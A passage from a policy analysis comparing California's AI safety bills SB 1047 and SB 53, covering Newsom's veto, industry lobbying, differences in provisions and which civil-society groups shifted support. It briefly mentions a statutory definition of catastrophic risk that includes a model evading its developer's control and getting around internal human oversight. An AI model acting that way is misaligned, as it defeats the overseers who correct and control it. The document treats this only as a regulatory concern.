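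Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving.

### Likeness and influence

Parts of this could have come from a harms-focused group. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Alex Hanna of DAIR had given examples such as pay-setting algorithms and facial recognition, all of which involve critical decisions or sensitive data. AB 2930, the discrimination bill that failed that August, also focused on important decisions.

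Newsom named no advocacy group in his veto message, and he did not make the crowding-out objection. He wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Eight trade groups and think tanks had made a similar argument when they asked him for a veto in August.

The California Chamber of Commerce had also made both of Newsom's main points, about high-risk uses and about dangerous models that were cheap to train, in its case against the bill. In a recap of the session, CalChamber (2024) counted the veto among its advocates' "major policy wins." A lobbying group has a reason to claim credit, though, and its record with Newsom that year was mixed. Of the bills it opposed, he vetoed 21 and signed 30.

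His public remarks also suggest that he was thinking about the industry. About two weeks before the veto, he said at a Salesforce conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. He then chose Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had campaigned against SB 1047, to help lead the experts who would propose new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI startup had raised $230 million.

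None of this proves that the lobbying caused the veto. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* stated as fact that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure", which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The evidence that business and academic opponents influenced him is circumstantial. The only evidence that the harms-focused groups did is that his arguments resembled theirs, and his arguments resembled the Chamber's at least as closely.

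### Reactions to the veto

Wiener and the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint statement on the day of the veto. In it, Wiener said that the governor had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms don't contradict each other, because a law can cover the wrong companies and still be too strict with them. Wiener made a better point about timing, saying he would have welcomed these criticisms from the governor's office while he could still have changed the bill. He also called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

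The sponsors responded to the veto as differently as they had approached the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called it a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Teri Olle of Economic Security blamed the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said young people would have to live with whatever damage AI caused.

Accountable Tech gave the clearest reaction of any group outside the safety movement, condemning the veto as a gift to the largest companies. The group had collected more than 7,000 signatures for the bill, and the sponsors had offered its communications director to reporters for interviews. Because it had already campaigned for the bill, its reaction is weak evidence of what groups that had stayed out of the fight thought.

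Newsom's expert group was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Senator Wiener's office, its task was to help California develop "workable guardrails" through a science-based analysis of frontier models and their risks. Wiener said in the September statement that he would work with the group.

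### How SB 53 developed

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing on 8 April, described a bill that contained only a plan for CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The bill had 16 supporters and no registered opponents, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May.

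The working group published its final report in June. Wiener then amended the bill to require developers to publish information about their safety practices, and trade associations began to oppose it. On 5 September the Assembly narrowed the bill so much that it needed another committee hearing, which was held six days later. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

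| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or something comparable | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
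| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None required |
| Transparency | Redacted safety protocol | Redacted safety framework, plus a report on each new model |
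| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on the risks | Employees who work on the risks |
| Cloud companies | Had to identify large customers and keep records | No duties |
| CalCompute | Unfunded plan | Unfunded plan |

The bills differ most on liability. A developer could have broken SB 1047 by releasing a model that was too dangerous. Under SB 53, it can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or ignoring its own framework. The law sets no standard for the framework, so a company that promises little can comply fairly easily.

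In the blackout example, where an attacker follows a model's instructions, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages. SB 53 might not treat this as a catastrophic risk, since its definition covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If the model had run the attack by itself and its developer had ignored its own framework, the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

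The September amendments to SB 53 dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside testers and auditors would have no protection under the bill, and called the penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

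SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 on transparency, at least on paper. For each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, though the public cannot see those summaries. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

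CalCompute changed least between the two bills. A 14-member consortium would again draw up a plan, now due by 1 January 2027, and again only if the Legislature funded it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). This time the bill reserved three seats for unions and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest representatives.

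Newsom's main argument against SB 1047 applies almost unchanged to SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, regardless of whether they are used in high-risk settings. CalChamber and two other trade associations made much the same point in their letter to the committee. They quoted the governor's own working group, which had advised against thresholds based on developer size because small companies could also build risky models.

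SB 53 does respond to Newsom's wish for adaptability, since the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. But only the Legislature can adopt them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds itself. His concern about size and cost cannot have been decisive by itself. He probably signed SB 53 because it required much less of companies and followed a report he had commissioned.

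### What the new bill can test

SB 53 had new wording but was still a bill about catastrophe. It should have changed some groups' positions if they had divided over SB 1047's wording, but persuaded few of them if they had divided over its emphasis on catastrophe.

In some ways SB 53 focused more on catastrophe than SB 1047 had. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, a danger that worries safety groups more than almost anyone else. It also requires large developers to explain how they would deal with a model that gets around human oversight inside the company.

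SB 53 offered even less than SB 1047 to people facing present harms. SB 1047's anonymous reporting channel would have been open to complaints about discrimination, but SB 53's internal channel is for catastrophic risks and breaches of the bill's own disclosure rules. An applicant rejected by a biased program would therefore have had slightly less reason to support SB 53.

### Which groups moved

The Assembly committee's list for 11 September 2025 has 56 entries in support. Encode appears three times under different names, so the real number is 54, compared with 39 supporters in June 2024. These are the positions of the groups that matter most for the comparison:

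| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| EFF | Support if amended | Not listed |
| TechEquity | Not listed | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support |
| Transparency Coalition | Not listed, criticized the amended bill as too weak | Support |
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| Iron Workers' district council | Support in April, not listed in June | Support |
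| California Labor Federation | Not listed, but named by the sponsors after the veto | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to Newsom | Not listed |
| National Organization for Women | Letter to Newsom | Not listed |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support in June | Not listed |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Not listed |

Oakland Privacy is the best evidence that the bills' wording affected groups' positions. It withheld full support from SB 1047, which required cloud companies to keep records about their customers, and supported SB 53, which did not. Its reasons in 2024 are unknown, so linking its change of position to that requirement is a guess. It already supported SB 53 in April 2025, when the bill had no rules on publishing safety information, and was still listed as a supporter after Wiener added them. The emphasis on catastrophe evidently did not deter it from supporting the bill.

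EFF is harder to explain. In 2024 it asked Wiener to cut SB 1047 down to CalCompute, and in April 2025 his SB 53 consisted of CalCompute and whistleblower protections. It lacked the customer records, shutdown powers and open-ended harms of "comparable severity" that EFF had criticized. If EFF had objected only to SB 1047's text, it should have been one of the easiest groups to win over.

The CalCompute plan may partly explain EFF's absence. EFF had wanted full state funding, but SB 53 provided no money and let the University of California take private donations if it hosted the cluster. EFF may also have had more urgent work. Its absence does not show that it opposed the bill or still thought catastrophic risk was a distraction.

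The objection to emphasis does not fit TechEquity and Common Sense Media well. Both work mainly on present harms and were missing from the lists in 2024, but in July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named them among SB 53's supporters. By September, other new supporters included the Center for Digital Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and several parents' groups. These organizations would be unlikely to have endorsed a law on catastrophic risk if they believed such a law would hurt the people they represent.

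In 2024 the Transparency Coalition complained that SB 1047 didn't address training data and had become too weak. SB 53 also didn't address training data and was much weaker, but the coalition supported it, perhaps because the veto had lowered its expectations.

The unions mostly kept their positions. SEIU and the Iron Workers supported both bills. The Labor Federation's appearance on the committee's 2025 list of supporters makes the sponsors' claim that it had backed SB 1047 more credible. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women are not on the list, which is unsurprising because in 2024 they wrote to Newsom only after the Legislature had voted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, is also missing, and the Secure AI Project replaced it as the third sponsor.

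The list still included no major civil-rights organization, and the Latino Community Foundation was no longer on it. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI were also missing, although SB 53 was a very different bill and no longer threatened to stop developers from releasing open models.

The opponents' positions changed less between the two bills than the text did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed both. The Chamber of Commerce, which had said in 2024 that no amendment could fix SB 1047, took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed the Chamber of Commerce simply as an opponent, which made it look as hostile to SB 53 as it had been to SB 1047.

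### Other explanations for the wider support

Wiener removed the release ban, the audits and the customer records between the 2024 and 2025 bills, so the lists don't show which change won a particular group over. A narrower bill is also easier to endorse, because an organization has less to study and fewer clauses to object to.

Some groups may not have endorsed the final text. The sponsors' coalition letter, as the Senate's analysts printed it, still described companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General, although the September amendments had redirected those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. A group that endorsed the bill in July was supporting a version with audits and larger fines. Its name on a September list shows that it had not withdrawn its support, which is weaker evidence than a new endorsement.

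The working group's report gave SB 53's supporters a source that was harder to dismiss as the work of the safety movement. Li had opposed SB 1047, yet she led a report that recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection. In their letter, the sponsors matched SB 53's provisions to the report one by one, while acknowledging that the report did not endorse any bill. The connection to the report probably helped with cautious organizations and with Newsom, but it cannot explain Oakland Privacy's support, which came before the final report.

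Anthropic endorsed SB 53 too late to explain much of the movement among civil-society groups. The company appears on the Assembly's list of supporters from 11 September but not on the Senate list that staff had verified two days earlier, while TechEquity and Common Sense Media were supporting the bill by July. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and that it would formalize what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. That is a good reason for a company to accept a law, but it also suggests that the law would not change the company's behavior very much.

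National politics had also changed. In April 2025, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the new administration was "shredding the guardrails" on AI. That spring and summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, until the Senate voted overwhelmingly in July to drop it. The ban would have threatened state laws on discrimination and deepfakes as well as laws on catastrophic risk. A harms-focused group could therefore have supported SB 53 partly to defend California's right to regulate AI at all. There is no direct evidence that this motivated any particular group, but it would help explain why so many joined at once.

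The confounding factors weaken the case that better drafting won over the new supporters. They do less to support the objection to focusing on catastrophe, because TechEquity and Common Sense Media, whatever persuaded them, did not consider that focus a sufficient reason to stay away. We can't conclude the same about EFF or ACLU California Action, because their silence in 2025 is as hard to interpret as it was in 2024.

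### Separate bills on auditing

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on auditing, AB 1405, had reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee by April 2025, months before the Legislature dropped the audits from SB 53. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary at the time, the bill would have created a public register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. It would also have protected some of the auditors' employees if they became whistleblowers, filling part of the gap in protection that SB 53 later left for outside testers.

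The SB 53 lists do not show where EFF, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity or the unions stood on AB 1405, or on SB 813, another auditing bill. A group could easily have supported SB 53 and disliked a register of auditors. It might have feared, for example, that registration would make an audit look independent even when the AI company had chosen and paid the auditor.
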